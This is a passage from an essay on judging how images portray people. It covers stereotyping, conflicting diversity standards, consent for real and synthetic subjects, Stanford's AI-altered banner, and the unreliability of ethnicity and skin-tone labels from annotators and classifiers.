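The remaining objection is that searchers who would have preferred the old results are worse off. In the related case of fairness to suppliers, Ekstrand and colleagues report that some researchers consider it unfair to searchers if results become less useful for the suppliers' sake. Other researchers have found methods that improve both accuracy and fairness, and there is too little evidence for a general conclusion. The objection therefore limits where the measure applies and how much weight it should get, but it doesn't justify ignoring the people shown.

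### The trouble with "authentic"

Inclusion of the people shown depends partly on whether pictures portray them authentically, but judging authenticity risks stereotyping them. According to Corvi and colleagues, a stereotype treats the members of a group as similar to each other and different from outsiders, and it implies that some trait marks the genuine member. Their example is "Gay men are not very masculine", which makes a masculine gay man seem less of a gay man. An evaluator who rewards "authentic" pictures can easily imply the same about people who lack the expected traits. Corvi and colleagues list telling people that they are not real members of their group as a way of demeaning them.

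For example, suppose evaluators rate ten wedding pictures of couples from an ethnic minority. They give 1 to each couple in traditional dress and 0.3 to each couple in ordinary suits and dresses. Seven couples in traditional dress and three in ordinary clothes average 0.79, while ten in traditional dress average 1. The search engine can therefore improve its score by removing every couple who married in ordinary clothes. Fraser similarly worries that politics that affirms group identities can pressure members to conform to one version of their culture.

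Judging pictures one at a time can also hold each picture to too high a standard, a problem that critics of art and film call the burden of representation. A picture of a deaf man losing his temper does little damage among hundreds of pictures of deaf people in other moods, but it may shape a viewer's whole idea of deaf people if she sees no other deaf person all year. Even so, it would be unreasonable to bar photographers from ever taking such a picture.

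I think this objection defeats any measure that scores each picture by how typical or traditional the people look.

A more modest test is still possible. Evaluators can check a single picture for errors, such as another region's wedding ceremony or an unusable Braille display. They can also check whether a whole set covers the range of lives that members of the group lead. Under this test, pictures of couples in ordinary clothes count as accurate, and removing them makes the set worse.

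### Disagreement about respect

A photograph shows a wheelchair user on a mountain summit, and the caption praises her courage. She may be proud of it, but other disabled people may find it patronising. Corvi and colleagues count glorifying a group as a possible form of stereotyping, so they would agree with the critics if the photograph and caption reduced disabled people to their bravery. It is unclear whose opinion the score should reflect.

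Part of this disagreement comes from vague definitions. Corvi and colleagues argue that the usual definition of stereotyping leaves people to rely on intuition, politics and their own experience, so tests of it vary considerably. Evaluators can reduce the disagreement by agreeing on what "demeaning" means before anyone rates a picture.

Some disagreement will remain under any definition. Diberardino and colleagues explain that individual reactions are also imperfect evidence. An experience can be unpleasant without setting back anyone's interests, and people who have adjusted their hopes to bad circumstances may not notice a setback that is obvious to others. One group member's approval or discomfort is therefore not enough to establish whether a picture is acceptable.

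Members of a group probably agree more about the worst pictures than about the best. Few female bricklayers would defend the pictures of toys and midriffs, though they might disagree about the ideal photograph of a bricklayer. If so, their disagreement undermines a finely graded score meant to represent the whole group, but a minimum standard can still work. Evaluators should also publish the spread of ratings, because the average can hide offense. If half the raters give a picture 1 and the other half are offended and give it −1, it has the same average as a picture that offends nobody and that everybody rates 0.

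### Flattering and accurate pictures

Suppose the residents of a poor district with broken drains prefer photographs of its market and football club. A councillor who sees only those photographs may conclude that repairing the drains isn't urgent. Similarly, Chien and Danks argue that software that depicts less-educated people as less creditworthy may correctly describe the present economy, and that governments could use this information to design better policy. Removing the association might even lead to loans for people who lack the support they need.

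A picture can respect people without flattering them, however. A photographer can show a woman walking past a broken drain as a competent adult on her way to work or as a nameless figure in the mud, without hiding the drain in either picture. If an accurate photograph lowers the value of her house, it harms her, but the photographer hasn't necessarily wronged her.

Accuracy isn't a complete defence either. Labels that call men "engineers" and women "smiling" may all be correct, but Katzman and colleagues argue that this pattern suggests looks matter more for women. Similarly, a thousand truthful photographs of the district's drains, with none of its market, would mislead people about the district. So evaluators need to check for accuracy, respect and relevant facts that the set leaves out.

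### Categories that people may reject

To compare how pictures portray different groups, somebody has to decide who belongs to which group. Katzman and colleagues warn that software that sorts people by appearance treats changeable social categories as fixed and natural. It also denies people the chance to identify themselves, and the labels can expose them to surveillance or violence. An evaluator who sorts faces into men and women leaves out non-binary people, even when the study is about how they are portrayed.

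Yet refusing to use categories can hide the problem. Katzman and colleagues imagine a picture of women suffragists marching, which software labels "people", "walking" and "street". These labels are accurate and assign nobody to a group, but they omit the reason for the march. Similarly, an evaluator who won't record gender can't discover that the only women among the construction workers are toys.

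Nizam and Davis show a way to partly avoid this objection. They put ethnic labels into prompts to steer an image generator, but they measure skin tone in the results rather than treating the labels as the identities of the people it draws. Evaluators could similarly start from the group named in a query or caption and ask how the picture portrays that group, without classifying any faces. The objection is therefore very serious for a measure that guesses each person's identity and stores the guess, but much less serious for one that relies on names people have chosen for themselves.

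### Three standards that conflict

People who argue about whether a set of pictures is fair are often applying different standards. Some want the set to match the population, some want equal shares for every group, and some want each group portrayed as it prefers. The diversity target that Mitchell and colleagues use can be set to either numerical standard, but it can't represent a preference about dignity or setting.

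Even the numerical standards can differ widely. Nizam and Davis built a tool that lets users choose a target and can use a language model to look up the relevant statistics. In their illustration for "doctor", the model returns 55.2 per cent white, 19.7 per cent Asian, 5.8 per cent Black and 19.3 per cent other. Under this target, about six in a hundred pictures would show Black doctors, compared with 25 if the four categories had equal shares. For "someone living in poverty", they say that no reliable data exist, so the tool defaults to equal shares of six skin types unless the user chooses another target. They don't try to determine which target is correct, because people may reasonably disagree.

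The people shown may also have their own wishes about how they are pictured. In an invented example, a hospital needs twenty pictures of nurses in a country where one nurse in ten is a man and nurses spend half their working time on paperwork. The national nurses' association wants to recruit more men and to show the public how skilled the work is, so it asks for five of the pictures to show men and for all twenty to show a nurse caring for a patient.

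| Standard | Men | Women | Pictures of paperwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the population | 2 | 18 | 10 |
| Equal shares of men and women | 10 | 10 | no requirement |
| Portrayal the association wants | 5 | 15 | 0 |

No set of twenty pictures can meet all three standards. The set that matches the population shows nursing fairly as it is, but it may confirm a schoolboy's belief that the job isn't for him. A set with equal shares might encourage him but mislead him about who his colleagues will be. The association's set might please its members but leave new recruits surprised by how much paperwork the job involves.

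The arguments for counting the people shown don't all support the same row. If pictures harm people by giving viewers false beliefs, the hospital's pictures should match the population. If they harm people by narrowing their ambitions, the hospital has a reason to show more than two men. Fraser's argument doesn't require any particular number, but it rules out a set that includes the men as a joke. The argument about having a say supports asking the association, although female nurses might object to giving men a quarter of the pictures when most nurses are women.

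A minimum standard of respect is compatible with every row, since a photographer can show two, five or ten men doing their jobs competently, at a bedside or at a desk. The stronger demand, that pictures portray a group as it prefers, can conflict with both numerical standards. Averaging all three into one inclusion score would therefore be a mistake, because nobody could tell from a low score whether the hospital's pictures showed too few men, too many men, or men doing too much paperwork.

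## Who is there to include when the person is a hired model or does not exist?

The hospital that needs twenty pictures of nurses could license photographs of models in uniform, photograph its own staff, alter old photographs with AI, or generate pictures of nurses who don't exist. A patient might not notice the difference, and an evaluator rating how the pictures portray nurses might give all four sets the same score. But different people could object to each set, for different reasons.

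### Hired models

A model release is a form that a photographed person signs to permit commercial use of their likeness. Stock libraries generally require one for every recognisable person in a picture they license for advertising. Some also use it to record the model's ethnicity. Models usually sign before anyone knows who will buy the picture, so they may appear in a hospital brochure one year and an advertisement for debt advice the next.

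A photographer can wrong a hired model by lying about how customers may use the picture or by not paying her, and a customer can wrong her by ignoring the limits in the release. For her, inclusion mostly means fair terms of work: a real choice, decent pay and some control over where her face appears. The picture doesn't show whether she had those terms, because a model can smile convincingly even if her agency cheated her.

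The model's release also gives only her own consent. A model who willingly poses as a bricklayer with a bare midriff may have no complaint, but the women who lay bricks for a living did not agree to be portrayed that way. Consent and portrayal therefore need separate checks.

AI editing makes it harder for a model to know what she is agreeing to. Juniper (2026) complains in *"Always AI-free" says iStock* that the company promises that people made every image in its library but encourages customers to change those images with AI. A woman who posed reading in a café may not have expected customers to put her in a different setting. Whether she has agreed to that depends on the wording of her release and the customer's licence.

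### People with no say in later uses

Most people in photographs aren't models, and many don't know where their pictures will end up. *CBS News misuses photo of Stanford Daily reporter in segment* (Davies, 2026) reports that CBS News mistakenly used a student newspaper reporter's photograph in a segment about AI-altered photographs of Stanford students. Such a photograph may be fine as a portrait, so a rating of the picture alone would miss the broadcaster's mistake in using it there.

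Some people would rather not appear at all. Pitzer College in California used a stock image on its support page for LGBTQIA+ students. TSL's *Pitzer College removes AI-generated image amid growing concerns* quotes a college official who said Pitzer uses stock imagery to respect students' privacy. This is a serious reason, because a student's face on such a page could reveal something she hasn't told her family. Boise State's *Reminder* (2026), however, bans both stock and AI-generated images from the university's marketing to keep its content authentic to its own people and places.

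A university that follows Boise State's rule has to photograph more of its own students, so it has more people to ask for permission. For these students, inclusion has to mean the chance to agree, refuse or withdraw, because a guaranteed place in the picture wouldn't help those who want to stay out of it.

### The Stanford banner

In 2024, three Stanford students posed with plates of food at a Lunar New Year dinner in a campus dining hall. One was Billy Ramirez, a Latino biology student. *Stanford Receives Backlash For Replacing Latino Student In Photo* (Maxwell, 2026) describes the other two as an Asian woman and a Latino man. According to Ramirez, the university had already used the unaltered photograph in promotional material.

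In September 2026, a different version appeared on a banner in a student housing centre. A Black woman had replaced Ramirez, the other two students had slimmer faces, and Stanford merchandise had replaced some of the original clothing. The university confirmed that its housing and dining department made the changes with generative AI, according to the student newspaper's main report, *University confirms use of AI-edited photo amid controversy* (Xu, 2026).

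Ramirez told Molloy (2026), whose article *Stanford R&DE Uses AI to Race Swap Students for Advertising* broke the story, that he first thought the edit was hilarious but became upset after comparing the two versions. He felt "silenced and erased from a representation that was supposed to include me". According to Raw Story's *Stanford caught in 'perfect storm' over fabricated diversity photo* (2026), he told CNN that he was upset mainly by the erasure of his Latino identity. He also grew tired of the publicity and told the student newspaper that he didn't want to be remembered as "the AI guy".

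The other two students stayed anonymous because people were harassing them. They wrote in a public letter that they felt embarrassed by the changes to their "ethnic facial features" and by comments online (Xu, 2026, *'The Other Two' students in AI photo controversy speak out*). They filed a discrimination report under Title VI, the American law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. They also demanded a public apology, an open investigation and a promise that Stanford would not create AI images of students.

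In their letter, they also accused universities of treating Black students as a marketing tool while doing too little to support them. The banner added a Black student to the picture while the Black share of Stanford's intake was falling, from 7 per cent in the undergraduate class of 2028 to 5.8 per cent in the class of 2029. The Hispanic share fell from 15 to 12.4 per cent.

Stanford's policy prohibits using AI to produce or alter images of its people, events, research, facilities or achievements. The university acknowledged that both the edit and the failure to disclose it broke this rule. It removed the banners and promised more staff training and a proper review of materials. Stanford's brand guide already asked photographers to portray people "with authenticity" and without heavy editing.

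The university was investigating by 1 October (Xu, 2026, *UGS lays out motion for student privacy amid AI controversy*). Later that month, the undergraduate and graduate student bodies both voted unanimously for an investigation and an apology. Their resolution, which the three students helped to write, also asked Stanford to check whether it had altered other pictures of students (Dunne, 2026, *GSC votes unanimously for University to investigate, apologize after AI photo controversy*).

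As of 22 October, reporters had not established who requested or approved the edit. *What the AI-altered banner should teach us* (Gupta, 2026) compares two earlier cases to show why this matters. In 2000 the University of Wisconsin–Madison admitted inserting a student of colour into a crowd on the cover of an admissions booklet, so somebody there had chosen the change. In 2025 police in Westbrook, Maine, asked ChatGPT to add their department's patch to a photograph of seized drugs, and the tool also distorted the packaging and removed some of the items. Ramirez is missing from the Stanford picture either way, but the fault depends on what the university's staff requested. If they asked for a Black woman, the fault is mostly theirs. If they asked for tidier clothes and failed to check the result, they were careless in a different way.

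Zachary Henderson, a law professor at Southern Methodist University, said in ABC News' *Students outraged after Stanford University uses AI to alter race* (2026) that he didn't think the removed student had any legal recourse. He thought the other two students might ask what they had consented to and whether the portrayal had harmed them. If he is right, a university takes a greater legal risk by slimming a student's face than by removing the student from the image.

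### A higher score with a student missing

Based on the students' ethnicities as given in news reports, the original photograph shows two ethnic groups and the altered one shows three, so the edit brings the picture closer to equal shares of Asian, Black and Latino people. The share of women rises from one third to two thirds, which is no closer to half.

The viewer's inclusion can rise too. Suppose three viewers each score everyone in the banner on gender and ethnicity, giving 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Each person pictured gets the lower of their two scores. A viewer's score can then be either the best or the average of the three results.

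| Viewer | Best, original | Best, altered | Average, original | Average, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian woman | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Latino man | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Black woman | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| All three | 0.67 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

If each viewer needs only one good match, the edit helps the Black viewer and leaves no other viewer worse off, because a Latino man remains in the picture. If each viewer averages over everyone shown, the Black viewer's gain equals the Latino viewer's loss. Neither method counts the removal of Ramirez himself as a loss. A company that used the first method would have a reason to repeat the edit.

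Rating the portrayals on the finished banner would miss Ramirez, who isn't on it, so an evaluator needs to compare the banner with the photograph it came from. Gupta proposes giving reviewers the originals and the edit histories. For a simple measure, evaluators could use the same records to note whether each real person in the source photograph is still there, whether anyone changed their face or body, and whether they agreed to the edit. On the Stanford banner, one of the three students is missing and the other two have altered faces.

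The practice is older than AI. Maxwell cites a 2013 study which found that college recruitment materials often showed a higher proportion of Black students than the colleges enrolled, and that Hispanic students were underrepresented. Replacing a Latino student with a Black one makes both mismatches larger.

### A defence of the edit

*In Defense of Stanford's AI Race Swap* (Patel, 2026), an opinion article by one of the students who broke the story, argues that the edit was a sensible means to a bad goal. Patel thinks universities pursue racial diversity for appearances, so they may as well achieve it with a short prompt. He considers this better than admitting unqualified applicants. He also compares the edit with sending a photographer to find a conveniently diverse group of friends, and claims the AI picture "actually avoids commodifying minority students".

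The comparison with the photographer is somewhat persuasive. Students who appear in every brochure because of their skin colour may reasonably feel used, and a generated student can't feel anything. Patel and the two anonymous students also see the edit as marketing, though they hold opposite views on diversity policy.

But the article gives no evidence that the minority students whom universities admit are unqualified. It also contains almost nothing about the people in the photograph. Stanford didn't spare a minority student by making this picture, because it removed one and altered two other students, at least one of whom also belonged to a minority. The defence would apply better to a picture in which every student was invented.

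### When nobody posed

Something close to that example happened at Stanford a month later. A web page about a planned campus centre showed an AI-generated marching band of white men in red blazers and fedoras. The university's marching band wears similar clothes, but it includes women and students of colour. The band's leaders complained, and the university soon replaced the image, according to Xu (2026, *Stanford removes all-white, all-male AI-generated depiction of marching band from website*).

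A university official replied that the figures were illustrative and did not depict real individuals or the band. She defended AI-assisted imagery as standard practice in architecture. Band members thought that several figures resembled them, which would make this partly a case about real people's likenesses. Sadie Taylor, the band's conductor, had another complaint that would apply even if the figures depicted no one real. She said that members work hard to encourage women and students of colour to join, and that the picture undid some of that work.

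Her complaint shows that there is still something to measure when the person shown is synthetic. A generated trumpeter has no interests and can't feel embarrassed, lose a fee or withdraw consent. But the band is real, and viewers may form an idea of it from figures who don't exist. The argument from recognition is that institutions can wrong people by treating them as less than full members of society, and it doesn't depend on anyone posing for a photograph.

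Whether the person shown exists can matter a great deal in pictures of poverty. In October 2025, the Guardian reported that stock sites including Adobe Stock and Freepik were selling AI-generated images of extreme poverty, and that aid organisations were using such images. Arsenii Alenichev, a researcher at the Institute of Tropical Medicine in Antwerp, had collected more than a hundred examples from social media, many of which repeated old stereotypes of starving or helpless children. The charity Plan International, which had used generated pictures of girls in a 2023 campaign against child marriage, said it wanted to protect the privacy and dignity of real girls.

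Protecting a real girl from exposure is a good reason not to photograph her, but it doesn't justify generating a more pitiful girl in her place. A mother can stop a photographer from posing her child in muddy water, and an aid worker at the scene may object too. When the child is generated, nobody is there to refuse on her behalf, so the only limits come from the person writing the prompt and the company running the software. A check on portrayal is therefore more necessary when the subject isn't real.

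The same applies to errors that outsiders don't recognise. Suppose a stock site sells a generated portrait of an Indigenous elder, with painted markings that belong to no nation or that only certain people may wear. No elder has lost control of their likeness, but the portrait misrepresents a community's customs, and customers may copy the mistake. Someone from the community would have to check the picture.

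### The people behind a synthetic person

Developers train image generators on photographs of real people. If a woman posed as a nurse, her photographs may have helped train a system that now makes hiring her unnecessary. She has a claim about consent and pay even if every nurse the system generates looks competent and dignified. Her contribution to any single image is probably tiny and very hard to trace, so a score for that image can't measure what anyone owes her. An evaluator would have to ask how the developer obtained the training photographs, what the releases allowed and who was paid.

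Other people lose work. In March 2023, Levi's announced a test of AI-generated models, made with the Dutch company Lalaland.ai, and presented it partly as a way to show more diverse models wearing its clothes. Critics asked why the company didn't hire more diverse people instead. Levi's then said that the test was no substitute for real action on diversity and that it did not plan to cut back on photographing live models.

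If a retailer that used to hire ten Black models now hires two but adds forty generated Black figures to its website, a head count of the Black figures shown would go up even though the retailer hires fewer Black people.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Black people shown, real or generated | 10 | 42 |
| Black models hired | 10 | 2 |

A customer sees about four times as many Black people, while four fifths of the jobs have gone. If the retailer had kept all ten models and used generated figures only for sizes and colours it had never photographed, nobody would have lost a job, and more customers could see how the clothes might look on them.

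A lost job is arguably an allocative harm, unrelated to how pictures represent people, and that is a good reason to keep it out of a portrayal score. But if the retailer advertises the pictures as evidence of its commitment to inclusion, it should still publish both rows of the table.

### What a label can do

Some rules deal with synthetic people directly. New York enacted a law in December 2025, due to take effect in June 2026, that requires advertisers to disclose conspicuously when they knowingly use a synthetic performer. The law defines this as a digitally created figure that gives the impression of a human performer but isn't recognisable as any real one. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. Fairleigh Dickinson University in New Jersey bans AI-generated imagery from its marketing altogether, and warns staff in its marketing guidelines that some state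 laws require disclosure and may impose fines (FDU, 2026).

Stock agencies have different policies on AI-generated pictures. Getty Images, which owns iStock, stopped accepting them in 2022. Adobe Stock accepts them if contributors label them, and asks contributors to confirm that the people shown are fictional or to supply releases for real ones. These rules protect customers from deception and real people from unauthorised copies, but they don't require the fictional people to be a fair portrayal of anyone.

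The *Guidelines for Use of AI-Generated and Edited Images* from Austin Peay State University in Tennessee have the same gap. They advise against AI-generated or AI-edited images of known persons, partly because such images aren't true representations even when they look similar. This advice would have covered Ramirez and the two students beside him. But an invented student is not a known person, so the advice doesn't protect the group she represents.

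Pitzer's stock image also had a label of sorts, an Adobe Stock title describing LGBTQ college students studying. The image was AI-generated, and the student Ezra Levinson pointed out that it contained pride flags that don't exist. An evaluator could have caught the flags, and a better generator could have drawn them correctly. But Levinson also objected that the college was putting its marketing ahead of its values at a time when she wanted to feel that it supported her. Correcting the flags or adding a caption saying that AI made the picture would not have answered that objection.

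## Can ethnicity and identity be read from a picture?

The figures in Pitzer's stock image were LGBTQ students only because somebody gave the picture that title. Their faces couldn't show it, and the only other clue was some made-up pride flags. An evaluator who compares how pictures portray different groups often has no title, only a face, some clothes and a background. She still has to decide which group each person belongs to, and her decision depends on how she defines membership.

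### Four meanings of a label

Suppose a woman with a Nigerian father and an Irish mother calls herself Black. Her skin is light brown, and a stranger who sees her photograph takes her for Brazilian. A dataset could record any of these facts under "race" or "ethnicity", and none of them contradicts the others.

| Label | Source | Photographed person | Synthetic person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-identified group | the person's own answer | available if somebody asks | none |
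| Perceived group | an observer's judgement | available | available |
| Ancestry | family history or a genetic test | available if somebody asks | none |
| Apparent skin tone | an observer or a measurement | available | available |

Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, divide these further, adapting a table by the sociologist Wendy Roth. The woman's answer to an open question about her identity may differ from the box she ticks on a form with five options. A stranger's judgement may change once he hears her accent or surname, and she may have her own idea of how strangers classify her. Hanna and colleagues leave ancestry out of their table, partly because geneticists have criticised the use of racial terms to describe it.

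A synthetic person has no ancestors and can't report an ethnicity. The prompt "an Ethiopian doctor" records only what the user wanted, and if two viewers disagree about whether the doctor looks Ethiopian, they can't settle it by asking her. For this reason, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) say in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* that race in generated images has no possible ground truth, meaning no correct answer to check a label against. An evaluator can record only the doctor's visible features and how viewers perceive her.

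Hanna and colleagues mainly object that researchers treat race as a fixed attribute of a person, like height, although governments and other institutions made the categories and keep changing them. In the American census, interviewers decided people's race until 1950, and from 1960 people answered for themselves, so the census data on race no longer measured the same thing. People's answers can also change. Studies have linked how people identify to their class and arrest history.

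Hanna and colleagues would still keep labels, because race affects how people treat each other whatever its origin. They want researchers to choose the kind of label that fits the question. If the worry is that pictures give viewers false beliefs, the perceived group matters most. Celis and Keswani (2019) point out in *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* that a page of chief executives who all look like men isn't diverse enough, whatever their true gender identities. Self-identification matters more if the complaint is about recognition. Billy Ramirez, for example, would have had the same reason to object to his removal from the Stanford banner if most viewers had taken him for white.

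### Traits that pictures rarely show

Many disabilities don't show in a photograph, and neither do most people's religion or sexuality. A wheelchair, a hijab or two men holding hands can be a clue. But most disabled people don't use a wheelchair, many Muslim women don't wear a hijab, and a woman in a headscarf may have lost her hair to chemotherapy.

Suppose a company photographs twenty employees, four of whom are disabled. One uses a wheelchair, and the others have epilepsy, chronic pain and partial deafness. An observer who counts from the photograph finds one disabled person, or 5 per cent, when the true figure is 20 per cent. If the company is told to raise its score, the easiest way is to add three wheelchair users to the picture. The score would rise to 20 per cent, but the three disabled employees the observer missed might lose their places to people with more visible disabilities.

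The problem goes deeper with synthetic people, because they have no hidden traits for an observer to miss. A generated man has epilepsy only if a caption or the scene indicates it. An evaluator studying how an image generator portrays epilepsy can therefore only examine what it draws when a prompt mentions the condition.

### What human annotators agree on

Many image datasets get their racial labels from annotators, who look at each face and choose a category. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, tested whether the same category means the same thing in different datasets. They took four face datasets that researchers use to test computer vision for bias, all with labels equivalent to Black, white, East Asian and South Asian. On each dataset they trained a classifier, a program that learns to predict the label from the face. They reasoned that each classifier would learn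 to label faces as its dataset's annotators did, so differences between the classifiers' predictions would reveal differences in how the annotators applied the categories.

A classifier trained on one of the datasets, BFW, matched 90 per cent of the labels on BFW faces it hadn't seen, but an average of 72 per cent in the other three datasets. A second classifier fell from 93 to 81 per cent, and the remaining two each lost less than five percentage points.

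The classifiers might have disagreed only because each was trained on different kinds of faces. To check this, Khan and Fu split each dataset into thirds and trained a classifier on each third. Despite having much less training data, classifiers from the same dataset generally agreed with each other more than classifiers from different datasets did. This suggests that the annotators' rules differed, though the gap was small and one of the four datasets was an exception.

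Khan and Fu also collected pictures of eight ethnic groups, two from each region the broad categories are supposed to cover. The table shows how closely the classifiers agreed, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Region's broad category | Higher agreement | Lower agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Gambian, 0.89 | Ethiopian, 0.58 |
| White | Icelandic, 0.94 | Sardinian, 0.49 |
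| East Asian | Korean, 0.96 | Filipino, 0.47 |
| South Asian | Bengali, 0.70 | Balochi, 0.35 |

These samples are small, with 27 to 49 faces per group, and Khan and Fu picked them from the web by hand. Still, it is plausible that the classifiers agree about people who look the way annotators expect members of the category to look, and disagree about the rest.

Agreement is therefore a poor measure of accuracy. Across the four datasets, "Black" was the most consistent category, at 0.78, and "white" the least, at 0.62. Khan and Fu think the score for "Black" is high because the datasets contain a narrow range of Black faces, so classifiers trained on them label only a narrow range of people as Black. They doubt that Black people are easier to identify.

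Hiring more annotators reduces careless mistakes but doesn't remove a stereotype that all of them share. Majority votes can also leave people out. Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021), in *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, asked three people to label each face in three lists of athletes and entrepreneurs, and dropped anyone on whom no two agreed. This removed between 2 and 6 per cent of each list. It is a reasonable way to clean data, but it excludes the people who don't fit the categories neatly.

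Some categories aren't mainly about appearance. In a study by Mucher and colleagues, two researchers sorted 300 generated portraits by race, and their overall agreement was 0.79. For "Hispanic", agreement among the two researchers and an AI classifier was only 0.46, and most of the disputes were over whether a figure was Hispanic or white. Better annotators would probably not help much, because the term refers to a connection with the Spanish language, and people with that connection can look like almost anybody.

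### How a classifier's mistakes distort a count

Software can label a million faces more cheaply than people can, but it learns from human labels and adds errors of its own. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) recounts a well-known 2018 test of commercial programs that guess gender. They were almost always right about lighter-skinned men but wrong about darker-skinned women more than 30 per cent of the time. The companies later narrowed the gap substantially. Even a program that labels accurately will leave a person out of the count if it doesn't detect their face.

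An invented example shows how such errors affect a head count. A set of pictures shows 1,000 people, of whom 100, or 10 per cent, belong to a certain group. A classifier correctly labels 80 of these 100, but it also wrongly assigns 5 per cent of the other 900, or 45 people, to the group. Its count is therefore 125, or 12.5 per cent, even though it missed a fifth of the real members. Because the group is small, a low error rate among everyone else produces many false members.

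If the evaluator knows both rates, she can undo the distortion:

corrected share = (reported share − wrong-assignment rate) ÷ (correct-label rate − wrong-assignment rate)

Here that is (0.125 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.10, the true share. But suppose she measured the rates on passport-style photographs, and the classifier wrongly assigns 10 per cent of people outside the group to it on stock pictures with dramatic lighting.

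| | Wrong assignments are 5% | Wrong assignments are 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Members labelled correctly | 80 | 80 |
| Others labelled as members | 45 | 90 |
| Share reported | 12.5% | 17% |
| Share after correcting for 5% | 10% | 16% |

The correction now barely helps, and she can't tell that from the result. Generated pictures pose a more basic problem, because she can't measure the rates against the truth, only how often the classifier agrees with human viewers. Mucher and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, as their classifier and found that its average agreement with the two researchers was 0.72, a little below the researchers' agreement with each other.

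Measuring inclusion of the people shown takes more than a corrected head count. Suppose, in the first version of the example, every picture of an actual member of the group is stereotyped and gets a portrayal score of −0.5, while everyone else's picture gets 0.8. The evaluator averages the scores of the 125 people the classifier assigned to the group: (80 × −0.5 + 45 × 0.8) ÷ 125 = −0.03. This average makes serious stereotyping look nearly neutral, because over a third of the pictures she scored show people outside the group.

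The 20 members the classifier missed also matter, because if it tends to recognise people in traditional dress and miss those in office clothes, the group's score will leave out the pictures that break the stereotype.

### When the labels decide what people see

Guessed labels do more damage when a system uses them to rearrange its results. Ghosh and colleagues studied a LinkedIn algorithm that reorders a list of people so that each group's share near the top at least roughly matches its share of the whole list. If 20 per cent of the people are Black women, the top ten should include at least two. The researchers ran it on lists of chess players, company founders and show-jumping riders, first with reliable labels and then with labels that several programs guessed from names or faces.

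For the chess players, reordering the list with guessed labels gave much less fair results than using reliable ones, and one program's guesses made the outcome worse than leaving the list alone. That program had labelled fifteen white men and two Asian men as Hispanic, and three Hispanic men as white. The algorithm therefore gave most of the places meant for Hispanic men to men who weren't Hispanic, and Hispanic men ended up with fewer of the top places than before the reordering.

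Among the founders, one program mislabelled three Black men near the top of the list, so the algorithm calculated that Black men were missing there and promoted two other Black men from far down. Black men then had more than their share of the top places, but anyone who checked only the program's labels would have seen nothing wrong.

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't feed guessed labels into such algorithms unless the guesses are extremely accurate. The race labels they treated as reliable were the majority judgements of crowd workers, so the study measures departures from perceived race, not from self-identified race. The study looked at lists of people, but an image search engine that reordered its pictures in the same way would presumably have the same problem.

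An algorithm could account for the uncertainty by treating a face as, say, 70 per cent likely to belong to a group. Ghosh and colleagues object that this makes results fair only on average over many rankings. That isn't good enough for the people in the pictures, because each page has to be fair by itself.

### Skin tone and light

Measuring skin tone instead seems to avoid the problem, because an evaluator can observe it without deciding anyone's ethnicity or identity. The traditional measure, the six-step Fitzpatrick scale, is poorly suited to this. Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, explain that dermatologists developed it to predict how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. It began with four types, and the two darkest were added later, so it still distinguishes light tones more finely than dark ones. The sociologist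 Ellis Monk designed a ten-step alternative, the Monk Skin Tone scale, to cover the range more evenly.

Schumann and colleagues, who include Monk, tested how consistently people use his scale. They photographed 19 people in good and bad light and asked paid annotators in Brazil, Ghana, Hungary, India and the Philippines to rate them. The middle rating was within one step of Monk's own for all but one of the 19. The average distance was 0.78 of a step in both good and bad light, so human viewers seem able to allow for lighting.

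But allowing one step either way is generous on a ten-step scale. If an audit counts steps 7 to 10 as dark, a person whom Monk would place at 6 can be rated 7 and counted as dark, which is not an error by the study's standard.

Ratings also varied with where the annotators lived. In a smaller test with five professional photographers in India and five in the United States, the Indian photographers tended to place a person at steps 3 to 5 when the Americans placed the same person at 5 to 7. The two groups differed significantly on only three images, but the larger study confirmed that ratings vary by region. Schumann and colleagues recommend ten ratings for a difficult image, two from each of five regions, instead of the usual three. For clear, well-lit images, one rating per region is probably enough.

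Software doesn't make allowances for lighting unless somebody programs it to. A common method, which Nizam and Davis use, measures the average colour of the skin in a picture and converts it into an angle:

angle = arctan((L* − 50) ÷ b*)

L* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white, and b* is how yellow the colour is. A larger angle means lighter skin. Suppose a woman's face has L* = 60 and b* = 18 by a window. Her angle is arctan((60 − 50) ÷ 18), or 29 degrees, which counts as "intermediate" on the usual cut-offs. If she moves into the shade and L* drops to 52 while b* stays the same, the angle falls to 6 degrees. That puts her two categories darker, past "tan" and into "brown", although her skin has not changed.

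Balestri cites experiments in which lighting, cameras and backgrounds shifted apparent skin tone by more than one Monk step. To reduce the effect, he estimates the colour of the light from the background, corrects the picture for it, and measures only areas that a program has identified as facial skin. He presents this as separating the lighting from the underlying pigmentation, which makes sense for a photograph. A generated face has no pigment or real lighting, so its corrected measurement is perhaps best understood as an estimate of the skin tone a viewer would attribute to the person shown after allowing for the apparent light.

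Even a perfect measurement of skin tone can't replace an ethnicity label. A Tamil woman and a Ghanaian woman may be at the same step on the Monk scale, and two sisters may be three steps apart. Nizam and Davis accept that a set of pictures could match a target for race without matching any particular target for skin tone. A skin tone audit can detect that a generator makes everyone pale, but not that every bride it shows in an Indian wedding is North Indian.

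### Asking the person

The obvious way to learn a photographed person's ethnicity and identity is to ask them. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, asked the people in FHIBE, a collection of 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people that Sony assembled for testing computer vision. The participants came from 81 countries and areas, agreed to this use of their pictures, and received a median of twelve times the local minimum wage. They can withdraw their photographs at any time and keep the money.

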